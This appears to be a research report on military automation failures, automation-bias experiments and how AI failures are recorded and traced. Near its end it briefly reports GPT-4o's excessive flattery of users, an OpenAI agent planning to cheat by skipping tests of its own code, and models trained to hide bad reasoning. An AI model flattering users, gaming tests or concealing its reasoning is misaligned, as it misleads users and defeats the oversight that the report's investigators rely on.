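In the Iraq war of 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system itself made errors, and its crews accepted them. Patriot's computers classify incoming objects and can run much of an engagement automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. These three friendly-fire incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's twelve engagements in the war.

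The Patriot system was supposed to recognise friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals with them, a technique known as identification friend or foe, but it did this badly. There was a further fault in the F/A-18C case. When Patriot radars operating close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews were fairly inexperienced and relied heavily on the computer's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) add in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice in the units favoured the automatic settings. A soldier who accepted the computer's classification was therefore doing roughly what the Army had taught him.

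Many people had noticed the identification problem before the war. It appeared in training exercises, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Nobody corrected this fault or taught operators about it. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the identification problem had never led to a robust fix.

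Afterwards the military upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. The task force also wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding doubts that more control alone would have saved the aircraft. Even an experienced operator has very little to check the computer against when he has a minute to decide and the identification signal is faulty. More human control would help only if the crew also had a second source of information, such as a radio call to someone who knows where friendly aircraft are flying.

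### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Its captain thought the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered throttle control moved to a neighbouring station. Steering control was moved there too, by mistake. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The ship turned left into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* calls this a "perceived" loss of steering because the steering itself had not failed.

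The ship's touch-screen system was running in a backup mode that let one station take over steering without the other's agreement. A large override button might have ended the confusion, but the people on the bridge disagreed about what it did. According to a safety consultant's account (Paradies, 2019), the helmsman thought it sent control to a station at the stern. The officer in charge of the watch thought it only switched the steering to manual, which she believed was already on, so the crew skipped that step. The Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), found that the crew regained control about three minutes after the alarm, too late to avoid the collision.

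Sailors had long known that the system was hard to use. They told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages because the display was so hard to read. The captain had got used to the backup mode, partly because he could not make sense of some automatic functions during sea trials. This mode lacked some of the built-in safeguards. Engineers called the system unstable, according to Longreads' summary of a ProPublica investigation. The Diplomat (2017) reports that on the day of the accident, senior officers had advised the captain to put extra people on watch earlier, but he wanted the crew to rest before entering port.

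The NTSB named the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to insufficient training and poor bridge procedures, as the probable cause and the backup mode as a contributing factor. In conclusions reprinted by PassageMaker, it also found that the touch screens' design had made the crew's errors more likely.

The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, and the captain pleaded guilty to negligence. The Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. According to Professional Mariner, the Navy decided to replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers, starting in the summer of 2020. It also uses the case in training, where the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the confusion over "who had control of what".

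### How far these lessons carry over to AI

Aegis, Patriot and the McCain's steering controls all followed rules that engineers had written, and none used machine learning. Only the Patriot shootdowns are a clear case of automation bias. The Vincennes crew misreported correct data, and the McCain's crew misunderstood which station was in control.

Of the lessons from the accidents, those about human behavior apply best to AI systems. A crew with one minute to decide still has only one minute when a neural network produces the classification. People can misread an altitude display, ignore a screen full of faults or follow the automatic setting with any kind of software. Overreliance is also a current concern, since the inquiry into the Minab school strike reportedly found it.

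The technical side of the older accidents carries over less well to AI. Engineers can usually trace a rule-based fault to particular lines of code and tell crews when to expect it, as they could have done with Patriot. A learned model's errors are more scattered. It may recognise a truck from one angle and miss it from another, and an update can move the errors elsewhere, so that what a crew has learned about the weak spots goes out of date. A wrong answer may also look more convincing. The Vincennes display held a correct number that a careful operator could have found, but nothing on the page shows that a chatbot has invented a map reference. AI errors are probably harder to notice than the errors in the older accidents were.

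### Do such accidents begin in acquisition?

Ding argues that investigations should start with the armed forces' purchase of the software, years before a failure, and not with the crew, as most do. Under the waterfall model, the buyer writes the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system in that order. Operators see the system near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

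He thinks that shutting out users causes accidents in three ways. Developers design confusing displays because nobody who has worked under fire points out the problems. They fail to foresee how troops will use the system. And when users find a hazard in late tests, the programme can no longer afford to remove it.

Patriot's clock became less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long. Soldiers did so in the 1991 Gulf War, and Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, discovered late that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money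 and issued the panel anyway.

Ding argues against two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that a small problem spreads before anyone can stop it. Complex systems need decisions from people on the spot who understand the problem, but tightly coupled systems need quick central control, and no organisation can fully provide both. In 1979, for example, US missile-warning computers reported a huge Soviet attack after someone loaded data from a training tape at the same moment as a brief circuit failure, a combination few people would have thought to test for.

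Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They studied organisations with good safety records, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and concluded that some can manage dangerous technology safely for years. These organisations learn from small failures, defer to experienced people whatever their rank, and let crews depart from procedure when safety requires it. On this view, the Patriot batteries needed better crews and habits more than a new design.

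Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled the flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles and shows them to users throughout. When the number of flights grew beyond what the program could handle, it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the developers had made several repairs, after testing them on a separate copy and talking to the program's users. Kessel Run had replaced a Lockheed Martin project begun in 2006, which had involved users very little even a decade after the requirements were set.

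All three theories find some support in the cases:

| Case | Fits normal accidents theory | Fits high-reliability theory | Fits Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A track number may have moved to another aircraft | Operators had little experience of Aegis in combat | RCA left out the altitude indicator that Jaffe wanted |
| Patriot | Neighbouring radars produced a false missile track | Inexperienced crews relied on automatic outputs | Known identification faults went unrepaired |
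| McCain | Steering and thrust could move separately, in a crowded strait | The crew was tired and poorly trained | The Navy did not consult its own experts on design for users |
| Kabul | Little: a complex, rushed operation had no such accident | Little: there was no time to build up routines | Developers and users repaired the program in hours |

Ding's theory is most convincing for Patriot. Testers, pilots and operators had all found the identification problem, so it was a recurring problem that a more alert crew could not easily have overcome. The Army Research Laboratory began its own review to examine Patriot operators' vigilance, but eventually warned against blaming them too much because the deeper faults lay in the system's original concept.

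The McCain case supports him less. The NTSB criticised the touch screens, but it found that the probable cause was poor oversight, training and procedures, which is closer to high-reliability theory. On the Vincennes, the missing indicator clearly made the task harder, but nobody can know whether a frightened crew would have read it correctly. Jaffe is also an engineer who turned out to be right, and people seldom tell stories about warnings that came to nothing. The auditors' interviews are better evidence because they took place before the shootdown.

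The Kabul case is even weaker evidence. It shows that developers who talk to users can repair a program quickly, but scheduling transport flights is very different from identifying a missile in one minute. According to Ding, the worst likely result of a software error was that a plane without refuelling support would have to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. He acknowledges that one mission is little evidence about years of operation, and that constant updates may not suit nuclear command systems.

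Ding's choice of cases is also a problem, because he compares three accidents under the waterfall model with one success under the newer method. To show that the waterfall model raises the accident rate, he would also need to count waterfall systems that worked safely and projects that failed under the newer method, and to look beyond the United States. The cases are a good reason to investigate procurement after every accident, but we can't tell from them how many accidents earlier contact with users would prevent.

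The theories can also be combined, as Ding suggests. A contractor who never meets the crews may build a needlessly complex system that is hard for even a well-run unit to operate safely.

### What the experiments found

Accidents show how a few crews failed, but not how often people accept wrong advice. To measure that, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

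After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly described the teammate as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. Some rounds included no advice and served as a control.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The researchers were most interested in how this varied with background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice and other factors held constant, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who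 know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts are better balanced.

Other effects were in the expected direction, and most were small. When the advice came from AI, people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. The description "extensively tested" raised switching by less than 2 points. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

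But the curve cannot by itself show who trusted AI too much, because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. Taking advice is hardly a bias in people that unsure of themselves. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

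In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they looked separately at wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for background and practice scores, predicted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

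The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure looks too high. The paper describes a filter that keeps only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the filter seems to have removed almost nothing. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 519. The paper counts 516. If the filter did fail, a cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

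The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the researchers think this may have helped. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public sample, took the survey three years later and were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. The model adjusts for background and practice scores, but it can't adjust for everything that leads a person to apply to a military academy.

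*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied serving senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, rather than cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone. The officers read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. The system's purpose, precision, human control, casualties and other features were varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. The officers also trusted AI more when it did not act fully on its own and when international rules governed it.

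The experiment measured officers' opinions of a described system, and none of them had to decide whether to believe its output. Their preference for precision is sensible, but it could also lead to automation bias, since people check accurate machines less. They also preferred human control, which would be equally sensible if the person in control could catch errors. But if Dickerson is right about people who merely approve outputs, human control might give officers confidence for the wrong reason.

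### From a survey to a crew in combat

A survey task can isolate one influence more cleanly than any accident inquiry. The participants who heard that the algorithm was well tested were chosen at random, so a difference in switching between the groups must come from the description or from chance. The results can therefore help a military decide which displays and training methods to put through a full trial with real crews.

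The percentages themselves should not be applied to combat. Half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, whereas an aid in service should be right most of the time, and crews may work with it for months before it makes a serious error. Long stretches of good performance seem to make people check less, and a 12-minute survey can't reproduce them. Participants also risked nothing, and they had no superior waiting for an answer, no colleagues repeating a wrong report and no missile that might be on its way. The Vincennes crew had more time than the participants but also had far more to do.

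The design may also have made people more careful than usual, because everyone had to look at the aircraft and give an answer before seeing the advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first and, if busy, might never form his own opinion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the more important kind when a recogniser misses a launcher without alerting anyone.

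### Helping people to notice and report

A display can show the software's level of certainty, for example with a faint outline for a 55 percent match and a solid one for a 95 percent match. Whether this helps depends on the user. West Point cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when told that their aid was well tested and 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. In the matched public sample, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. People may need training before a statement about reliability affects their decisions. The stated certainty must also be correct, and a model can report 95 percent certainty when it misidentifies a snow-covered tractor.

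An independent check has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an output and verify it for themselves. Explanations that are too simple, or too demanding to follow, can increase misplaced trust. For target recognition, the software could hide its label until the operator has made a first judgement. That would be too slow against an incoming missile, but it would often be practical for a planned strike on a building. The check should use different information from the software's, because two people who look at the same faulty identification signal will probably make the same mistake.

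Training crews with faulty outputs is reasonable, but only indirect evidence supports it. People may check less when a machine is always right, so trainers could mislabel some targets in exercises, leave others unlabelled, and tell the crew afterwards what it missed. Trainers could use the share of planted errors the crew caught to estimate how many real ones it overlooks. A crew that catches 12 of 20 planted errors is probably missing many real ones too. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, though, and too many could teach a crew to distrust a good system.

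One-step reporting would help with errors that crews notice but work around, as the McCain's sailors did when they switched off their touch screens. A single button could save the image, the software's output and the state of the display, and let the operator add a comment after the mission. None of the experiments tested such a button, so its effect on the number of reports is unknown. Most missed targets would still go unreported, so somebody would also have to review a random sample of the video in which the software flagged nothing.

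## How is a failure recorded and traced to its cause?

A report button helps only if the report reaches someone who can find the cause. In the US armed forces, an AI failure might go into any of six kinds of record: a deficiency report, a closed-loop corrective action system, a hazard log, a mishap investigation, a cyber incident report or a civilian-harm assessment. None is specific to AI, and which one a failure goes into depends largely on who or what was harmed.

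### Records that start with a fault

A deficiency report is a formal report by a user or tester that equipment does not work as it should. It doesn't require any injury or damage, so it suits problems such as a screen that draws the same red box around objects identified with low and high confidence. But the crew has to see the problem as a defect, and an operator who rejects a wrong label may feel he has simply done his job and not report it.

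Closed-loop corrective action keeps a reported failure open until engineers have found its cause and verified a fix. The US Department of Defense's guide to this process is a short handbook, *Failure Reporting Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995). SAI Global's catalogue entry, *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), lists the stages as reporting, analysis, verification, corrective action and close-out. Suppose a radio fails on a test bench. A technician records the symptoms and serial number, and a laboratory finds a cracked solder joint. The factory changes its soldering, testers try a batch of new radios, and a Failure Review Board closes the report. Under guidance from The Aerospace Corporation (2011), such boards also consider the wider implications of a failure, for example whether other satellites contain the same part.

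The handbook also covers software problems, and someone must check each report for accuracy. According to GlobalSpec, another standards catalogue, the work should be coordinated with configuration management, which tracks the version of every part of a system. This coordination is essential for AI, because engineers can do little with a report without knowing which model was running.

Engineers can also record a danger before anything has gone wrong. The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to unplanned death, injury, illness or damage. If a contract includes the standard, the programme office and the contractor must keep a hazard log that both can use. Each entry gives the hazard, the mishap it could cause, the assessed risk, the possible countermeasures, the ones chosen, evidence that those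 worked, and the official acceptance of any remaining risk.

For most hazards, risk combines severity and probability. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is "critical" if it could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, and "marginal" if it could cause a lost working day or cost at least $100,000. If a fatal mishap is unlikely but possible, the risk is serious. If it is improbable, which generally means a chance below one in a million, the risk is medium.

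The standard treats software differently, because the odds that a single software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead combine severity with the amount of control the software has. Autonomous software that could kill requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety tests. The standard doesn't require the code analysis if the system has several independent safeguards. These rules suit a target recogniser badly. A programme office might count the crew as a safeguard, although crews often accept wrong labels, and the code of a learned model shows very little about which objects it will confuse.

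In a 2023 briefing, Green noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. Hales set out the steps towards its successor, MIL-STD-882F, the same year, and DeLuca described the working group in 2024. MIL-STD-882F does not seem to have been published. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence buyers, dates the current edition to 27 September 2023.

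The programme office must keep the hazard log up to date for as long as units use the system. The standard also includes a task for reviewing deficiency reports and mishaps, but a contractor has to do it only if the contract names it. One office could therefore hold a crew's complaint while the hazard log in another still shows the old risk.

### Records that start with harm

Mishap investigations have the clearest thresholds. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction last amended in 2019, officials first establish whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, and then whether anyone intended that outcome. An event is a mishap only if it did harm that nobody intended. Its class depends on the worst injury or the total cost. The instruction's own amounts, which start at $2 million for Class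 A, are out of date. The Naval Safety Command publishes newer ones:

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that costs working time beyond the day or shift |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Other recordable injury |

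The Navy also has a Class E, which starts at one dollar of damage. If a recogniser mislabels 30 tractors in a month and crews reject every label, there is no damage, so officials end the mishap procedure and "consider" treating the event as a near miss under their own service's guidance. Each service must have a procedure for events below the thresholds, but it can decide what that procedure involves. The U.S. Air Force's rules, for example, are in its *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021).

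Under the money thresholds, a serious fault in cheap equipment can also rank low. A destroyed aircraft normally counts as Class A, but the Department of Defense excludes drones of up to 1,320 pounds from this rule. If faulty navigation software crashes a $20,000 drone into an empty field, the loss falls below Class D, even if the same software flies a thousand other drones.

The instruction also lacks a category for software. It sorts mishaps into aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicle, ground and afloat, so anyone who wanted to count those involving AI would have to read the reports one by one. Services must classify human errors under a common scheme, but the instruction sets out no such scheme for software errors. This makes patterns easier to find in human errors than in software errors.

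The instruction exempts damage and injury caused by direct enemy action. That is reasonable for a truck that drives over a mine, but it makes the record of a lost drone depend on why the drone was lost, which may be hard to judge. Officials may treat the loss as exempt if the enemy jammed the drone, but they should investigate if its software failed.

A civilian-harm assessment examines whether a military operation killed or injured civilians. It is the most likely way for a mistaken strike to be discovered, but an assessor can establish that civilians died without learning how software had ranked the target. Finding that out requires connecting the strike to earlier records. A warning is of no use unless it is linked to the target's entry, and in the Minab case an analyst's note reportedly wasn't. Cyber incident reports cover intrusions and other suspicious activity on military networks.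 They might include an enemy's attempt to poison training data, but they probably wouldn't include a model's errors when nobody had tampered with it.

### Two investigations of one accident

After a serious mishap, the US military often runs two investigations. The safety investigation exists only to prevent another mishap. The legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public disclosure. Nobody may work on both, and full-time safety staff may not sit on legal boards, but safety investigators share facts and physical evidence with the legal investigators. Friendly fire always requires both investigations, whatever the cost of the damage.

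The Department of Defense keeps safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones because it wants witnesses to talk openly. An operator might, for example, have spent weeks confirming an image-recognition system's alerts without looking at the images. He could lose his job if he admitted it, yet his admission might be the most useful evidence in the inquiry, because it would lead investigators to examine the display and the workload as well as the one wrong label.

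In aviation, friendly-fire and complex-system mishaps, a safety investigator can promise such a witness confidentiality. The promise must be explicit and documented, and the investigator may make it only when it is needed to get the witness's full cooperation. Commanders cannot then use the statement to discipline the witness, and lawyers cannot use it to decide who pays. The protection doesn't cover the same facts if the witness also tells them to a legal investigator, and a judge in a criminal trial can order limited disclosure. If safety investigators discover a crime that helped to cause the mishap, they must suspend their work and notify criminal investigators.

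The privilege that protects testimony also covers the safety investigators' analysis, findings on the cause and recommendations, and the public cannot obtain any of these through freedom-of-information requests. A safety centre can release a version without names, dates and other identifying details. But if a mishap is so well known that readers would still recognise it, the centre must withhold the report, so the public may learn least about the accidents that interest it most. The senior members of the armed services committees in Congress can read the privileged parts at a briefing but may not pass them on. The department may release findings from mishaps more than 30 years old.

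After a fatal accident involving AI, the public would therefore probably have to rely on the legal investigation to explain the cause. Raw data from the recogniser might also become public, since the department generally allows uninterpreted flight-recorder data to be released after a security check. An engineer's reconstruction of the accident for the safety board would stay privileged.

Confidentiality plausibly makes witnesses more honest, though the instruction contains no evidence of how much. A narrower rule could keep witness statements confidential but let the military publish what engineers found in the model. The argument against publishing is that an enemy could also use those findings, for example by parking launchers in conditions where the recogniser misses them.

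### What a record of an AI failure needs

Conventional failure reports are written for parts that break. The fields in PPI's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* include the part and serial numbers, the manufacturer, the total operating time, the symptoms, and what happened to the failed item. An AI model does not wear out, so its operating time explains little. Every copy of a given version is the same, so a serial number doesn't help much. The failed item is a file, and copies of it may still be running on many other drones.

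*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends what information should be available to investigators when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, causes harm. They need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper recommends including some of this in every report and having developers keep the rest in case an investigator requests it.

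A usable failure record for a military recogniser needs at least seven fields. The entries below come from an invented case in which a drone's recogniser labels a tractor as a rocket launcher.

| Field | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Model and data version | Recogniser 4.2, compressed for the drone's computer; October training set |
| Settings | Alerts appear above 70 percent confidence |
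| Input | Ten seconds of original video |
| Output | "Rocket launcher", 91 percent |
| What the user saw and did | Red box with no percentage; operator zoomed in and rejected the label after 14 seconds |
| Conditions | Snow, low sun, height 1,200 metres, no jamming |
| Can the error be reproduced? | Not yet tried |

Without the video, an engineer has only the operator's word that the object was a tractor. She also needs a record of what was on the screen to tell whether the display made the error harder to spot. Saving ten seconds of video for each of 200 alerts in a shift, at five megabits a second, takes only about 1.25 gigabytes. But the drone may crash before anyone can copy the data, and launchers the system misses still leave no record because they trigger no alert.

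For a chatbot, an investigator needs a longer record that includes the user's exact request, any documents the chatbot consulted, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been changed. An investigator could not have found that cause from the users' questions and Grok's answers alone.

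### From the first report to a verified fix

In the invented case, the operator files a deficiency report that evening and attaches the record. An engineer replays the video on her workstation, where the full-sized model scores the tractor at only 62 percent, too low for an alert. She might have closed the report there, but the record lists a compressed model, so she runs that version on the type of computer the drone uses and gets 91 percent.

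She now knows that the error is real but not what causes it. The tractor in the video carries a long folded boom for spraying crops, and there is snow on the ground. She takes 400 stored pictures of tractors, 100 for each combination of boom and snow, and counts how many the recogniser labels as launchers:

| | No snow | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Boom | 4 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

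Snow alone hardly affects the error rate, and a boom alone affects it only slightly, but together they produce an error in almost a third of the pictures. The training set contains hundreds of launchers in snow and only 12 tractors. The recogniser may have learned to label a vehicle as a launcher when it has something long on top and is in snow.

To test this, the supplier adds 600 new pictures of snowy tractors with booms and retrains the model three times to allow for variation between training runs. The three new models mislabel 3, 4 and 6 of the 100 test pictures. As a control, the supplier also trains three models with 600 extra pictures of tractors in summer, and these mislabel 24, 29 and 33. Simply adding more tractor pictures would not have been enough, so the lack of snowy ones was probably a main cause.

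One of the retrained models becomes version 4.3. Testers try it on 300 pictures that the developers have never seen, and it mislabels 9, compared with 90 for the old version. They also repeat the earlier tests, and version 4.3 finds 88 of 100 real launchers in snow, compared with 92 for version 4.2. The difference could be due to chance, but it needs a larger test because a missed launcher can also kill. If the larger test shows no real drop in detection, the review board closes the report, the programme office updates the hazard log, and the tractor pictures are added to the regression test.

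The Department of Defense ranks training and procedures below design changes, and advises against relying on them alone when a hazard could kill. A notice warning crews about tractors in snow would have been quicker than a design change, but under that advice it should not have been the only fix.

Nobody was hurt in this case, so the failure could have gone unrecorded or unexplained at almost any point. The operator could have rejected the label and flown on without reporting it. The mishap procedure would have ended at its first question, there was no civilian harm to assess, and no intruder had accessed the network. Even with a deficiency report, the engineer probably could not have reproduced the error if the record had been less complete.

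The same wrong label could have led to very different records:

| What happens next | Likely record |
|---|---|
| The operator rejects the label | A deficiency report, if he writes one |
| The drone crashes as it turns for a closer look | A mishap report, graded mainly by the cost of the damage |
| A missile kills the farmer | A civilian-harm assessment; a mishap investigation only if officials consider the outcome unintended |
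| A missile kills allied soldiers | Both a safety and a legal investigation |

The farmer's case is uncertain because the crew meant to destroy the vehicle but not to kill a farmer. If all four events happened in one winter, four offices might each hold a report on the same flaw in version 4.2 without knowing about the other reports.

### Why causes are hard to find in learned models

The engineer in the invented example had an easy job because she had the original video and the version of the recogniser that failed, and it gave the same answer each time. Real investigators may have none of these advantages.

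The error is spread over the model's many learned values, so even with good records, engineers won't find a single faulty line of code. They can find the conditions in which the error appears and test explanations by retraining the model, as with the snow and the boom, but that takes time and many pictures.

Developers are sometimes unsure what caused a failure in their own systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI was unsure even though it had the model, the training data and the engineers who had made the changes.

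Ezell and colleagues suggest sorting possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the AI, contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, and cognitive errors come from how the AI handled the information it had. The lack of snowy tractor pictures in the training set is a system factor, and the snow at the front is a contextual one. A supplier can add the missing pictures, and a commander can stop using the recogniser in snow. The groups overlap, but an investigator who considers all three is less likely to stop at the first plausible explanation.

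Chatbot errors can also be hard to reproduce because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a chatbot drops the word "unconfirmed" from a summary in one run out of 20. An engineer who repeats the request ten times has a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of seeing no error, and could easily close the report as a false alarm. She would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the result.

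Some newer models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its own code. But Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising such reasoning during training can produce a model that hides its bad behaviour. The text is worth saving, but it can't prove why a model did something.

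Updates can destroy the evidence. If the supplier replaces version 4.2 before the engineer has replayed the video, she can learn very little from a harmless result from version 4.3. The new version might have fixed the fault, or it might still fail, but on slightly different pictures. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models will probably make this problem more common. Armed forces can avoid it by keeping a copy of every version they have used, along with its settings and the means to run it. If a model runs only on the supplier's computers, they need the supplier to do this.

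Outsiders have to guess much more. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, had experts classify 41 incidents from the civil AI Incident Database by the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. The experts marked 49 percent of their labels as known and 51 percent as only potential. The 49 percent figure overstates how well they knew the causes, because a system's goal is nearly always known. If every goal label was certain and the percentages cover all the labels together, only about 39 percent of the other labels were known. The experts assigned an average of almost four technical causes to each incident. Outsiders studying military failures usually have even less information than these experts did.

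### How a compulsory log performs

Compulsory reporting should get more failures recorded, but the Pentagon's experience with cyber incidents shows that the reports may still be of little use. Staff must enter every cyber incident in the central Joint Incident Management System within 6 to 24 hours of discovering it. In November 2022 GAO published an audit of the reports from 2015 to 2021. According to The Record's *Majority of DOD cyber incident reports are incomplete, GAO finds*, 91 percent of them lacked the date of discovery, so the department could not tell whether staff had met the deadline. The article also states that 68 percent did not include how the attack had arrived.

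The form was much of the problem. The department's manual required 46 fields, but the system made only 13 of them compulsory. Staff could leave out the effect on operations, and the form had no field for the root cause or the systems affected.

An AI log could avoid some of these gaps, because software can automatically record the model version, settings, input and output. People would still have to add what the operator was thinking, and engineers would have to return weeks later to enter the cause. The Record notes that staff also rarely updated their cyber log reports as they learned more.

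The audit covers the log up to 2021. Officials told GAO in 2022 that they were considering a new system, so the percentages may no longer apply. Reported incidents fell from 3,880 to 948 over the years GAO examined. With so many blanks in the reports, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from safer networks and how much from staff reporting less.

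## What must happen after a failure, and who decides?

A complete record of a failure protects the next crew only if somebody acts on it. Some decisions after a failure take seconds and others take months, and different people make them. An operator can stop one drone but cannot withdraw its software from a hundred others. The engineer who can repair the software usually has no part in deciding when units may use it again.

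### From holding fire to returning to service

A full response has nine steps. Neither the American nor the British rules on military AI set out the whole sequence, so the table shows who would normally decide at each step in a force organised roughly like theirs. The programme office manages the system's purchase and upkeep. The safety authority judges risk and is independent of the unit and the programme office.

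| Step | Who normally decides |
|---|---|
| Put the system in a safe state | The operator, or the system itself |
| Warn other users | The commander within the unit, the programme office beyond it |
| Keep the evidence | The commander |
| Judge the severity | The commander at first, then the safety authority |
| Restrict or suspend use | The commander for the unit, the programme office or safety authority for everyone |
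| Find the cause | The supplier and the programme office |
| Repair | The supplier proposes, the programme office approves |
| Regression-test | Military testers |
| Return to service | The official who approved the system originally, or a deputy |

Suppose a drone is searching for armoured vehicles at night, and its software labels an ambulance as a troop carrier. The operator recognises the ambulance on the thermal camera and cancels the attack. The operator's first task is then to put the drone in a safe state, where it can do the least harm. This drone can hold fire and circle, though landing might be safer if its navigation had failed. But an air-defence system that stops firing during a missile attack endangers everyone it protects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, therefore requires careful thought about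 whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning keep working, perhaps with fewer functions.

Other crews need a warning even if nobody knows the cause yet. A specific warning, such as "version 4.2 may label ambulances as troop carriers at night, so check the thermal image before approving an attack", is more useful than "software unreliable", which could lead crews to ignore good alerts. The commander also has to stop anyone from restarting or updating the drone's computer until a technician has copied its logs, because a restart can remove both the fault and the evidence.

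Nobody was hurt, so the severity depends on what could have happened and how often it might happen again. If 40 drones use this version, each encounters two ambulances a week, and the software mislabels 3 percent of them, crews will face about 2.4 errors a week. That is serious enough to restrict the system at once. The commander can ban night attacks in her own brigade, but only the programme office or the safety authority can ban them in every brigade.

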